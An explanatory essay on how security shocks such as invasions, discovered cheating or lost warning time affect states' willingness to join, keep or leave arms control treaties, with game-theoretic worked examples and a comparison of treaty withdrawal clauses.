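# How security shocks change states' willingness to join and stay in binding arms control treaties

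## What a security shock is and where it can act on a treaty

Finland joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, in 2012 and had destroyed more than a million mines by August 2015, according to the convention's page *Finland*. In July 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs wrote in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that it was leaving because of how Russia's war against Ukraine had affected the security of Finland and Europe.

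Arms control treaties are agreements in which states, often rivals, accept limits on the weapons they may build, keep or use. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue prepared for the US Congress, borrows a definition of arms control as "military cooperation between potential enemies", meant to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. Some of these treaties have two parties, like New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026. Others include nearly every state, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to which all but four belong. In each case a state gives up a freedom that it may later want back, often just after a frightening event. But frightening events have also led states to negotiate.

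### The stages of commitment

A state commits itself to a treaty in steps, and it can change course at any of them. Governments can drop a negotiation without legal consequences. American and Russian officials held two rounds of talks on strategic stability in July and September 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they scheduled no more.

Signature is a state's formal statement that it intends to join. If a treaty also requires ratification, a signatory has not yet accepted the treaty's terms, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state that never signed can sometimes join in a single step, called accession, as Finland did with the mine ban.

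Ratification is the later act by which a state takes on the obligations, and it often needs a legislature's consent. In the United States, the President sends the treaty to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee may recommend it, oppose it, pass it on without a view, or do nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee does nothing, the treaty stays there from one Congress to the next. On the floor, senators can attach reservations and other conditions by simple majority, but the final resolution needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. With all 100 voting, 34 opponents can stop a treaty. A successful vote only permits the President to ratify the treaty, and the President may still decline, as Arthur Rynearson pointed out in an interview published by the U.S. Senate.

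This process can take years, and circumstances can change before it is complete. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear forces, in 1991, but it entered into force only in late 1994. Its successor, START II, was signed in 1993 and never entered into force. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, three years after the United States had signed it.

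A state must then carry out the treaty by destroying weapons, reporting numbers and admitting inspectors. At this stage it can slow down or cheat without any formal act. It can also suspend the treaty, declaring that it will stop carrying it out without leaving, as Russia did with New START in February 2023. Withdrawal is legal exit, usually after a notice period. Many treaties allow it through a supreme-interests clause, which a state can use if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A treaty with an end date can also expire. New START did so in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on strategic offensive arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast.

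Each state determines who decides on withdrawal. International law governs when the obligations end, but not how a government decides to end them, according to *Treaty Exit*, a law-school text. In Finland, the President decided after Parliament had consented, under the procedure in the Foreign Ministry's *Government proposal on withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention submitted to Parliament*. American presidents have mostly acted alone. According to *Treaty Exit in the United States*, they have ended dozens of treaties that way since *Goldwater v. Carter*, a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court let President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan stand. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty this way in 2002.

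In Section 1250A, Congress barred the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO when acting alone. The provision appears to be the first statute of its kind for any treaty (Sokol, 2026, *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*). The Justice Department has claimed since 2020 that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the President, and no court precedent directly settles the dispute.

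So the American rules make it easier for a shock to keep the country out of a treaty, or take it out, than to bring it in. A shock can keep the country out by alarming 34 senators, and can probably take it out of a treaty it has already joined by alarming only the president. For a shock to bring the country in, the president and up to 67 senators have to come to support the treaty and keep supporting it through months or years of procedure.

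### What counts as a security shock

A security shock is a sudden event or discovery that changes a state's estimate of the threat it faces. In *Known Unknowns* (2008), Nathan Freier of the US Army War College used a similar term, "strategic shock", for an event that forces sudden, unanticipated change in how the Defense Department sees threat, vulnerability and its own response. Freier was mostly worried about unconventional, nonmilitary disruptions. The events relevant to arms control are narrower, but his emphasis on perception still applies. Discovering that another state has cheated for years can be a shock even if nothing else happened on the day of the discovery. A violent event may hardly be a shock if leaders fully expected it.

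Three other things can move a state's treaty policy and pass for a shock.

A slow shift in power is not a security shock. A neighbour whose economy grows faster for twenty years becomes more dangerous, but no single event marks the change. China's nuclear expansion, which led the first Trump administration to ask that China join arms control talks, was closer to a slow shift than to a shock. The line is not always sharp, since a slow build-up can come to light all at once. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can hide, and not from economic growth.

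The effect of a change of government is harder to separate from that of a shock. The George W. Bush administration doubted the worth of formal arms control treaties on principle. It first intended to cut American nuclear forces without one, and wrote the cuts into a treaty only because Russia insisted. The attacks of September 11, 2001 came eight months after it took office, and the United States was out of the ABM Treaty the following year. Because the exit followed both the election and the attacks, its timing alone cannot show how much the shock contributed.

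A government may also name a threat as a pretext for something it had already decided to do. A pretext is more likely if the state began preparing to leave before the event, or if the weapon it would be free to acquire would be of no use against the threat it names. Delay is weaker evidence of a pretext than it seems, because only the event has to be sudden, and a state's response can take years. Finland announced its withdrawal in April 2025, more than three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. However, the longer a state takes to respond, the more time other causes have to affect its decision.

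Shocks also differ in what a state learns from them. An attack or invasion mainly shows other states the attacker's intentions. Russia already had the army it sent into Ukraine in 2022, but the invasion changed its neighbours' beliefs about how it would use that army. A rival's new weapon changes what other states know about its capabilities, whatever the rival intends. India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests of 1998 were shocks of this kind, and defensive systems can be too. The Congressional Research Service thinks that "Golden Dome", the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, may affect future arms control talks with Russia and China.

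Discovered cheating damages a treaty directly, because it lowers confidence that states are obeying its limits. The United States accused Russia of violating the 1987 Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance, and left in August 2019. Losing an ally's protection is a shock even if the rival does nothing. States protected by another country's nuclear weapons have less reason to build their own, and that reason returns if the protection ends. An American exit from NATO, which Section 1250A forbids a president to carry out alone, would be a shock of this kind for some thirty countries.

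The remaining type is a loss of warning time, which often occurs together with one of the others. For example, a new missile near a border is a new weapon, and it also means an attack could arrive sooner.

### Warning time

Start a clock at the first detectable sign of a rival's hostile step. The interval from that sign to the moment when the step takes effect is the warning time. The threatened state cannot use all of it, because somebody has to notice the sign and somebody has to decide what to do:

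*time left to act = time until the step takes effect − time to detect it − time to decide*

In a hypothetical case, a missile lands 30 minutes after its launch first becomes visible. Radar operators and analysts need 5 minutes to be sure of what they are seeing, and leaders need 10 to choose a response, which leaves a margin of 15 minutes. The rival then moves its launchers closer, without adding any warheads, and the flight time drops to 10 minutes. Detection and decision still take 15 minutes, so the margin falls to minus 5 and the missile lands before the leaders have chosen a response.

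The same sum can be done in months for a breakout, which is a move from compliance to a forbidden capability, made secretly or faster than others can respond. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a banned weapon after the first detectable traces of the work appear. If inspectors find the traces after 3 months and other governments take 4 more to agree on a response, the response window is the remaining 5 months. If the state expels the inspectors and the others have to rely on satellites and spies, detection might take 9 months. The window is then 12 − 9 − 4 = −1 months, so the state has the weapon a month before the others agree on a response. They have lost time because detection is slower, even though the state builds no faster than before.

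A state must also be able to carry out its plans in the time it has left. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, has said that leaving the mine ban will let Poland mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat, as European Pravda reported in *Финляндия планирует сделку о покупке миллиона противопехотных мин* (2026). This assumes that the mines are already in stock. Finland, which destroyed its stock, now plans to buy a million new ones for about €100 million. It hopes to sign the contracts by the end of 2027, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*, and the full order will arrive only in the 2030s.

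A notice period can further shorten a state's response window. The mine ban requires six months' notice before withdrawal. If a state with a five-month response window waited for proof of the threat before giving notice, it would still be bound by the treaty when the window closed. A government that foresees this has a reason to leave before it knows whether it will need the weapon.

But treaties also give states more time to respond if a rival cheats. Inspections and data exchanges help states detect violations sooner, and the Congressional Research Service lists early warning of evasion among the main benefits of arms control. A ban that makes a rival dismantle its weapons factories also lengthens the time it would need to rearm. Debs and Monteiro's model helps explain why detection matters. In the model, peace holds when military investment is fully visible, because the threat of preventive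 war deters any attempt at a large and rapid gain in power. When a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete a buildup before its rivals can respond. Knowing this, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

### The puzzle

When a government discovers that its neighbour is more dangerous than it had thought, the weapons it has renounced become more valuable to it, but so does the neighbour's renunciation of the same weapons. The threat therefore gives the government more reason to leave the treaty and more reason to stay, and we cannot tell from the size of the threat alone which effect is larger.

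As tension with Russia grew in the late 2010s, some in the American policy debate argued that it strengthened the case for negotiated limits on both sides' forces. The Trump administration answered that Russia was unwilling to negotiate them, and that arms control restricted American flexibility too much and other countries' capabilities too little. The administration denied that limits on Russia could be obtained, without denying that they would be valuable. The effect of a shock therefore depends heavily on whether the treaty covers the rival and whether the frightened state believes the rival will comply. Russia had never joined the mine ban, so Finland had little benefit from limits on its rival to weigh against the limits on its own forces.

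Herzog (2025) observes in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that far more states have permanently renounced nuclear weapons than not, even though doing so is risky for any state because nobody can predict the security environment decades ahead. Herzog sorts scholars' explanations into five camps: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits of membership, and domestic politics. Security shocks belong most obviously to the first. The other four still operate during a shock, and Herzog expects several causes to contribute to any one decision.

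### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a greater threat may push a state toward or away from a treaty, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Treaty texts specify exactly how states may withdraw, but not whether a frightened government will follow those terms. Motive and sequence have to be studied through case histories, which can show who changed their mind and in which week. But historians write about dramatic cases, and so much changes at once in a crisis that the effect of the shock is hard to isolate. Comparing several states that went through the same shock gets around part of this problem, because any difference in their choices must have another cause.

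Statistical studies cover many states and decades, but their measures of threat are crude, and a correlation between threat and staying out of treaties may reflect a third factor. Survey experiments are the only evidence with random assignment. Researchers show a threat to some respondents and not to others, so a difference in answers can be attributed to the threat, but the respondents are mostly members of the public, who do not ratify treaties. Inspection records help answer the narrower question of whether good information about a rival has been enough to keep a worried state in a treaty. No such record exists yet for agreements on artificial intelligence. Researchers can work out what the assumptions in draft texts and mathematical models imply, but the rest has to come by analogy from weapons that states have already tried to limit.

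## Theory: why a greater threat can push a state either way

Rival states have no court or police force above them to enforce their promises. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that under these conditions, even states that would all prefer to be left in peace face a security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. The British were right that the new German fleet was aimed at them, but they often overlooked that their own fleet already threatened Germany.

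Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, while a more fragile state has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Americans disagreed about how fragile their country was when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. A shock that uses up a state's margin of safety can move its leaders from the first view to the second, even if they trust the rival no less than before.

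### Gray's paradox

Jervis thought rivals could still cooperate under the right conditions. The strategist Colin Gray was much more pessimistic. In *House of Cards* (1992), he described an "arms control paradox" in which the more two states are inclined to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, so they can reach agreements only when they hardly need them.

Gray reasoned that states arm because of political rivalry, which a treaty on weapons leaves in place. He had already argued in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982) that the American-Soviet talks of the 1970s foundered because the two sides had too few interests in common, and that the agreements they did reach only recorded the existing balance of forces. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies the same reasoning to Russia and China, arguing that the United States does not need arms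 control with Britain or France, and that agreements with adversaries are either impossible to conclude or unlikely to serve American interests.

Hostile states have concluded arms control agreements, including the ABM Treaty of 1972. Trachtenberg replies that the ABM Treaty was a bad bargain because the greatest Soviet build-up of weapons for attacking American forces came after it. Even if he is right, this bears on whether the United States should have signed, not on whether frightened states will sign.

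The paradox is also hard to test, because whenever two rivals sign a treaty, a defender of Gray can reply that their relations must have been good enough. A fair test has to measure their hostility before negotiations start, since negotiating may itself reduce it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* responds to the paradox by arguing that pursuing restraint can help improve political relations as well as depend on them.

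### Limits bind the rival too

Charles Glaser objected in 1994 that a threatened state, even one that cares only about its own security, might sometimes be safer seeking arms limits and avoiding an arms race than building more weapons (summarised in Risse 2022, *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*). Much depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is easier, and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

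Risse builds on this, arguing that a threat increases the drawbacks of a state's own arms limits and the benefits of its rival's by similar amounts. The two effects should then cancel out on average, and Risse reports no overall effect in countries' votes at the United Nations. But the two effects need not be equal, and they were far from equal for Finland, whose rival had never joined the mine ban.

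### A worked example

Suppose two rivals choose every year whether to arm or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff R, and if both arm, each gets P. If only one arms, it gets T, for temptation, and the other gets S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest payoff, followed by R, then P, then S. In any single year, each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and get P, even though both would get R if both held back.

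The threat of retaliation can change this if the game has no known last year. Suppose each state holds back until the other arms, and then arms for ever. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the future, so that a payoff of 1 next year is worth δ today. A state that keeps to the treaty gets R every year, which is worth

*R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)*

A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth

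*T + δP / (1 − δ)*

Keeping to the treaty is at least as good as cheating if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

*δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)*

The numerator is what a state gains in the year it cheats. As that gain rises, a state has to care more about the future to resist cheating. As mutual arming gets worse, P falls, the denominator grows, and a state needs less patience to resist.

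| Situation | T | R | P | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Cheating pays more | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| An arms race is worse | 5 | 3 | −3 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Both changes together | 7 | 3 | −3 | 4/10 = 0.40 |

Before the shock, a state with a δ of 0.6 values the treaty at 3/0.4 = 7.5 and cheating at 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, so it complies. If T rises to 7, the value of cheating rises to 8.5 and the treaty collapses. If P also falls to −3, the value of cheating drops to 7 − 4.5 = 2.5, and the state has a stronger incentive to comply than it did before the shock.

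A new weapon that would give its sole owner a decisive lead raises T, while a crisis that shows both sides how an arms race could end in war lowers P. Many shocks do both. With these numbers, if T rises to 7 and P falls to −1, the effects cancel exactly, as Risse expects, and the threshold returns to 0.50.

### What the example assumes

The formula does not include S, but S must stay below P. Suppose S is −2, and a shock lowers P to −3 without changing S. A state would then rather be the only one disarmed than take part in an arms race. It would no longer want to carry out its threat to arm forever, so its rival could exploit it. Jervis calls this game Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other has to back down. The threshold therefore falls to 0.25 only if the shock also makes it worse to be the only one disarmed.

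The example also assumes that a state discovers cheating within a year. If discovery takes two years, the cheater collects T twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs, the lowest workable δ rises from 0.50 to about 0.71. A state that loses its inspectors or satellites can lose its reason to comply even if no payoff changes.

In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) criticises prisoner's dilemma models for not letting states use their weapons, and builds a model in which they can attack as well as arm. In one outcome of this model, two equal states build up arms until a sudden one-period breakout would no longer be worthwhile for either, and then stop. If states behave this way, the safest treaty might leave both sides with some weapons, since a small secret build-up matters more when the other side has none.

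Finally, a δ above the threshold makes lasting restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that expect each other to arm will both keep arming, however patient they are. The example also assumes a treaty already exists, but a frightened state may still have to negotiate one.

### How long leaders expect to need the treaty

The weight on the future, δ, depends on patience and on how likely leaders think it is that the treaty will still matter next year. If a government values next year at 0.9 of this year and thinks the treaty has an 80% chance of still mattering, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is enough to resist a T of 7. If a shock cuts that chance to 60%, δ falls to 0.54, which is too low.

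Leaders who conclude from a security shock that war will come within months have little reason to protect a treaty whose benefits take years to arrive. Gray's pessimism is most convincing in this case. Leaders who expect decades of hostile peace after the same shock have more to lose from a permanent arms race.

### What a state believes about its rival

The argument so far assumes that each state is sure the other will hold back if it does. But an invasion may convince the victim's neighbours that the attacker would cheat on any treaty it signed. Trust here means believing that a rival would rather return restraint than exploit it.

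Let p be the probability that the rival is trustworthy in this sense, and suppose that an untrustworthy rival always arms. Holding back is worth the risk if

*p × (gain if the treaty works) ≥ (1 − p) × (loss from one year of being cheated)*

For the state with a δ of 0.6 and the original payoffs, restraint gains 7.5 − 6.5 = 1 if the rival also shows restraint. If S is −2, restraint loses P − S = 3 when the rival does not. The state therefore has to be at least 75% sure that its rival will show restraint, and an invasion that lowers its confidence from 80% to 50% ends its own.

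If the invasion also lowers P to −3 and S to −6, the loss from being cheated is still 3, but the gain from a working treaty rises to 7.5 − 0.5 = 7. The state now needs to be only 30% sure, so it restrains itself even though its confidence has dropped to 50%. Its choice depends on both its distrust and how bad the alternative has become.

States can also be unsure whether a rival can bear the strain of higher military spending. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* models two states in a dispute where this is in doubt for at least one side. In the model, arms control is difficult just when the dispute and the doubt could lead to war, which supports part of Gray's paradox. An arms race does not necessarily make war more likely, and can make it less likely by reducing the uncertainty. Hostility and doubt together can therefore block a treaty, but the model does not cover rivals who know each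 other's strength well and are still afraid.

### Promises that a stronger rival would break

Even a state that knows its rival's intentions today may worry about what the rival will want once it is stronger. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) studied two sides that bargain over a stream of benefits while power shifts between them. The currently weaker side has to buy off the stronger one with promises about the future. If the shift is large and fast enough, the weaker side is certain to want to break those promises once it has gained power. The stronger side foresees this and uses its power while it still can.

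To see why, suppose states A and B divide something worth 100 in each of two years. A has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance next year. If A fights now, it expects 80% of 200, less war costs of 20, which is 140. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most 100 this year. Next year B could expect 80 from a war, less costs of 10, so it will insist on at least 70 and leave A no more than 30. Peace is worth at most 130 to A, so A fights.

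B would gladly have promised A 50 next year to prevent this, but A knows that B would break the promise. If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 70%, B could expect just 20 from fighting next year. A could then keep up to 80 that year, and peace would be worth as much as 180 to A.

A sudden loss of warning time can create the same problem even if the rival's forces don't grow. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, Powell showed that this is equivalent to a large, rapid shift in power.

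Powell's model is about war, and how it applies to treaties depends on what causes the shift in power. If the rival is gaining strength from something the treaty doesn't limit, a frightened state has reason to leave early and rearm while it is ahead. But if the shift comes from military investment, as Debs and Monteiro think most large and rapid ones do, a treaty that visibly stops the investment removes the reason for acting first.

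### Whether doubt can help

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book on the roughly 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, that uncertainty can make an agreement possible, though it looks like an obstacle in most of the arguments above. Negotiating isn't worthwhile for a state that is sure its adversary will cheat. If the state becomes less sure, an agreement is still risky but might benefit it.

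Vaynman treats a rival as having either a strong or a weak incentive to cheat. A state's uncertainty is greatest when it thinks the two are equally likely, and small when it is 90% sure of either one. Uncertainty can therefore rise whether the state previously trusted or distrusted its rival. A state that was confident its rival would cooperate may have relied on informal restraint, and now hedges by asking for a formal agreement with some exchange of data. If it was instead confident that its rival would cheat, it may now risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspections.

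In the earlier example, where the arms race was worth −3, the state needed to be 30% sure that its rival would comply. If its confidence rises from 10% to 40%, the treaty becomes worth trying, even though the state still thinks cheating is more likely than not. Inspections should help further by shortening the time a rival could cheat undetected. But they also expose a state's own secrets, which is the obstacle Coe and Vaynman stress in their model of why agreements are rare.

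Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders intended to keep to limits. Soviet officials were trying to interpret Reagan's weakened position at home. The two countries signed that December, and Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible. This case alone can't establish that, because Gorbachev's policies also gave the Americans encouraging evidence about Soviet intentions. Broader support comes from Vaynman's earlier statistical work, which, as Risse describes it, found that pairs of states were more likely to enter formal arms agreements when one of them was going through domestic upheaval.

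Amy Nelson reaches almost the opposite conclusion in another 2026 book, *The Arms Control Paradox*. She argues that growing uncertainty makes agreements more necessary but also extremely hard to reach. She had pointed out in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018) that negotiators are themselves vulnerable to the uncertainty they are trying to reduce.

The disagreement is partly about what people are uncertain of. Vaynman focuses mostly on doubt about whether a rival is willing to comply after its politics change. Nelson includes uncertainty from new technologies, private companies and a larger number of powers, which may leave negotiators unsure which weapons to limit. Vaynman also says that, to help arms control, news has to make a state less certain about its rival. By that standard, a new leader in the rival state can help arms control, but an invasion that confirms a neighbour's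 worst suspicions can't.

### Strong and weak states

The same shock can matter more to one state than to another. In Jervis's example, Britain after the Napoleonic Wars could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had made its intentions clear. Austria, with strong powers on several sides, would already have been in grave danger by then. Small or exposed states have less time to find out whether they have misjudged a threat, so they should react sooner.

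Risse adds that major powers can shape treaties to suit themselves. Other governments met many American demands during the Arms Trade Treaty negotiations because they wanted American support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. A minor power threatened by a major one may therefore expect a treaty to restrict its own forces and leave its rival's mostly untouched. Two major powers can each block terms that favour the other, so a threat from one should not reduce the other's support in the same way.

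A weak state also has a reason to want arms control more. It can't win an arms race against a great power, so a treaty that restrained that power would be unusually valuable to it. Risse's argument depends on such treaties being rare. *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) gives some support for this. The stronger side accepted a loss of relative power in only seven of 29 European agreements on non-nuclear forces since 1918.

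Lippert expected the stronger side to make concessions when it saw its surroundings as fairly safe, thought the military balance was unstable and was struggling to pay for its lead. Four of the seven cases fit. In the other three, including the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, the stronger side made concessions when Lippert expected it not to, probably because the limits mattered little to its overall security. If Lippert is right about the conditions, a shock that makes a strong state see its surroundings as dangerous will make it less willing to give up its lead.

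### Predictions the evidence can test

The arguments lead to different expectations about what states will do after a shock:

1. If Gray is right, states that have just come close to war should sign few agreements, and those few should limit weapons that neither side much wanted. A treaty that gave up valued weapons soon after a crisis would count against the paradox.
2. If limits on a rival matter as Glaser and Risse think, a threatened state should leave treaties its rival never joined before it leaves treaties its rival obeys.
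3. Shocks that reveal the danger of an arms race should bring states to the table. Those that reveal cheating, or make a sudden lead more valuable, should drive them away.
4. Across many countries and years, Risse expects threats to have little average effect on support for arms control, with a drop among minor powers that face major ones. Gray's paradox implies a drop for everyone.
5. Among states hit by the same shock, those with the least territory and warning time should leave first, if Jervis is right about vulnerability.
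6. When a state expects a rival to overtake it soon, Powell's reasoning implies that it will refuse or leave a treaty that does not limit the source of the rival's growth.
7. On Vaynman's account, political upheaval inside a hostile state should be followed by more agreements, with strict inspections. On Nelson's, greater uncertainty should be followed by fewer.

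## What treaty texts say about leaving, and what happened when they forbade it

Governments agree on how to leave a treaty before they know what security shocks they will face. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares this to discussing divorce before a wedding. The wording they choose determines how quickly a state can lawfully leave after a shock.

The table compares the exit articles of seven treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) bans nuclear weapons for its members, none of which has any. It entered into force in January 2021, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In the table, "supreme interests" means a supreme-interests clause, which in these treaties covers only extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject.

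| Treaty and exit article | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Does war block the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Art. X | 25 years, then indefinite by a decision of 1995 | Supreme interests | 3 months | No |
| ABM Treaty (1972), Art. XV | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 6 months | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Art. XIII | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 3 months | No |
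| INF Treaty (1987), Art. XV | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 6 months | No |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), Art. 20 | Unlimited | None required, but the state must fully explain its reasons | 6 months | Yes, until the conflict ends |
| New START (2010), Art. XIV | 10 years, plus up to 5 by agreement | Supreme interests | 3 months | No |
| TPNW (2017), Art. 17 | Unlimited | Supreme interests | 12 months | Yes, until the state is no longer at war |

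Under the supreme-interests formula, the state that wants to leave judges for itself whether extraordinary events justify its exit. It must describe those events in its notice, but none of the seven treaties lets the other parties veto the exit, even if they find the description absurd. The requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject is a little stricter. A state alarmed by a neighbour's tanks would have to explain what they had to do with nuclear weapons before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though a determined government could probably find a connection.

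The effect of an exit also depends on how many parties the treaty has. When one party leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends for both, so the United States could not escape the ABM Treaty's limits in 2002 without freeing Russia from them too. A state that leaves a treaty with many members normally frees only itself, and its rivals in the treaty remain bound unless they withdraw too.

### Leaving in wartime

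The bar on wartime withdrawal in the Mine Ban Convention and the TPNW comes from the laws of war. Under the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, a state at war that announces its withdrawal remains bound by them until peace returns. Without that rule, a government could discard the protections during a war, when they are meant to apply.

As a side effect, the same rule in the Mine Ban Convention gives a government that may one day need mines a further reason, besides the notice period itself, to leave early. A state that is in an armed conflict on the day its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over, even if it gave notice in peacetime and a neighbour attacked in the fifth month. Ukraine, which was already at war and could not leave, declared a suspension in 2025 instead, although the convention has no article on suspension.

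### "Never", for as long as a state remains a member

Members of the TPNW promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make or possess nuclear weapons. The Mine Ban Convention uses the same words, and the Biological Weapons Convention nearly the same. Kupriyanov, a commentator on withdrawal from such treaties, finds it paradoxical that a state promises never to hold a weapon in a treaty it can leave within months.

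Lawyers can reconcile the two by reading "never in any circumstances" as a ban on exceptions for members, and not as a rule about how long a state must remain a member. The phrase rules out the kind of exception that many states claimed when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and germ weapons. Those states reserved the right to use the weapons against an enemy that used them first.

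This answer is legally sound but may do little to reassure a neighbour, who may feel safer with a permanent promise than with one that can be ended on three months' notice. What a departing state can lawfully do also depends on its other obligations. A state that left the Biological Weapons Convention would be free again to make and store biological weapons, but general customary law would still ban it from using them, as would the Geneva Protocol if it had joined.

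### When the text is silent

Some treaties contain no exit article. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets default rules for them. Article 54 allows a state to leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty without an exit article only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice.

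The lawyers who drafted Article 56 disagreed about which treaties imply a right to leave. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared one of the drafts, thought that alliances and trade treaties did, but that peace and disarmament treaties continue indefinitely. Helfer describes the final article as a compromise that lists no categories and refers only to the treaty's nature and the parties' intentions. A state could therefore argue that it has a right to leave a disarmament treaty with no withdrawal clause, but the argument would not be strong.

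The default rule has had some effect. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that nobody could leave it, and the Secretary-General said North Korea needed every other party's consent. North Korea appears to have given way, and in 2000 it submitted a long overdue report under the treaty. But its security did not depend on leaving. Staying in meant submitting a report and suffering some embarrassment, a much smaller sacrifice than a threatened state may think it makes when it gives up a weapon.

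Governments have also ignored the rule. In 1971 Senegal renounced two conventions on the law of the sea that had no withdrawal clause, and Britain refused to accept that Senegal could do so. The United States left another treaty without a withdrawal clause, a protocol on consular disputes, with immediate effect instead of giving the required year's notice.

### Changed circumstances

Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, is very hard to use in practice, even though it seems to fit security shocks. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the effect of the change must be "radically to transform the extent of obligations still to be performed". A state cannot use the article to leave a boundary treaty, or if its own breach caused the change.

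Most security shocks fail the test about obligations because they make a treaty more dangerous to keep without changing what it requires. If a state has promised to keep no landmines and its neighbour then invades a third country, the state must still keep no landmines. A shock may also fail the test of foresight, since governments that write a supreme-interests clause have foreseen that a serious threat might arise.

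The International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty on this ground. In 1997 Hungary argued that the end of communist rule, among other changes, had freed it from a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. The court ruled that these changes had not radically transformed Hungary's obligations, and that such arguments should succeed only in exceptional cases.

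### Exit as insurance

Helfer argues that negotiators keep writing exit clauses, even though these let frightened states leave, because they work like an insurance policy. A government can't predict conditions twenty years ahead, and it will promise more, and more readily, if it can get out when things go badly. An exit clause also encourages a state that can no longer bear the limits to leave openly instead of cheating.

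A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a treaty is worth 4 to a state in ordinary times, but a shock with a 20% chance of occurring would make membership worth −20. If the state cannot leave, the treaty's expected value is

*0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2 − 4 = −0.8*

and the state stays out. If it can leave after the shock, and loses only 2 while it waits for the notice period to end, the value becomes

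*0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8*

and it joins. However, its rival gets the same right. If the state expects the rival to walk out whenever limits become inconvenient, the treaty is worth less than 4 in ordinary times. Once that value falls below 0.5, the state stays out even with its own exit guaranteed. Helfer adds a related cost: states that expect others to leave have less reason to spend money on complying.

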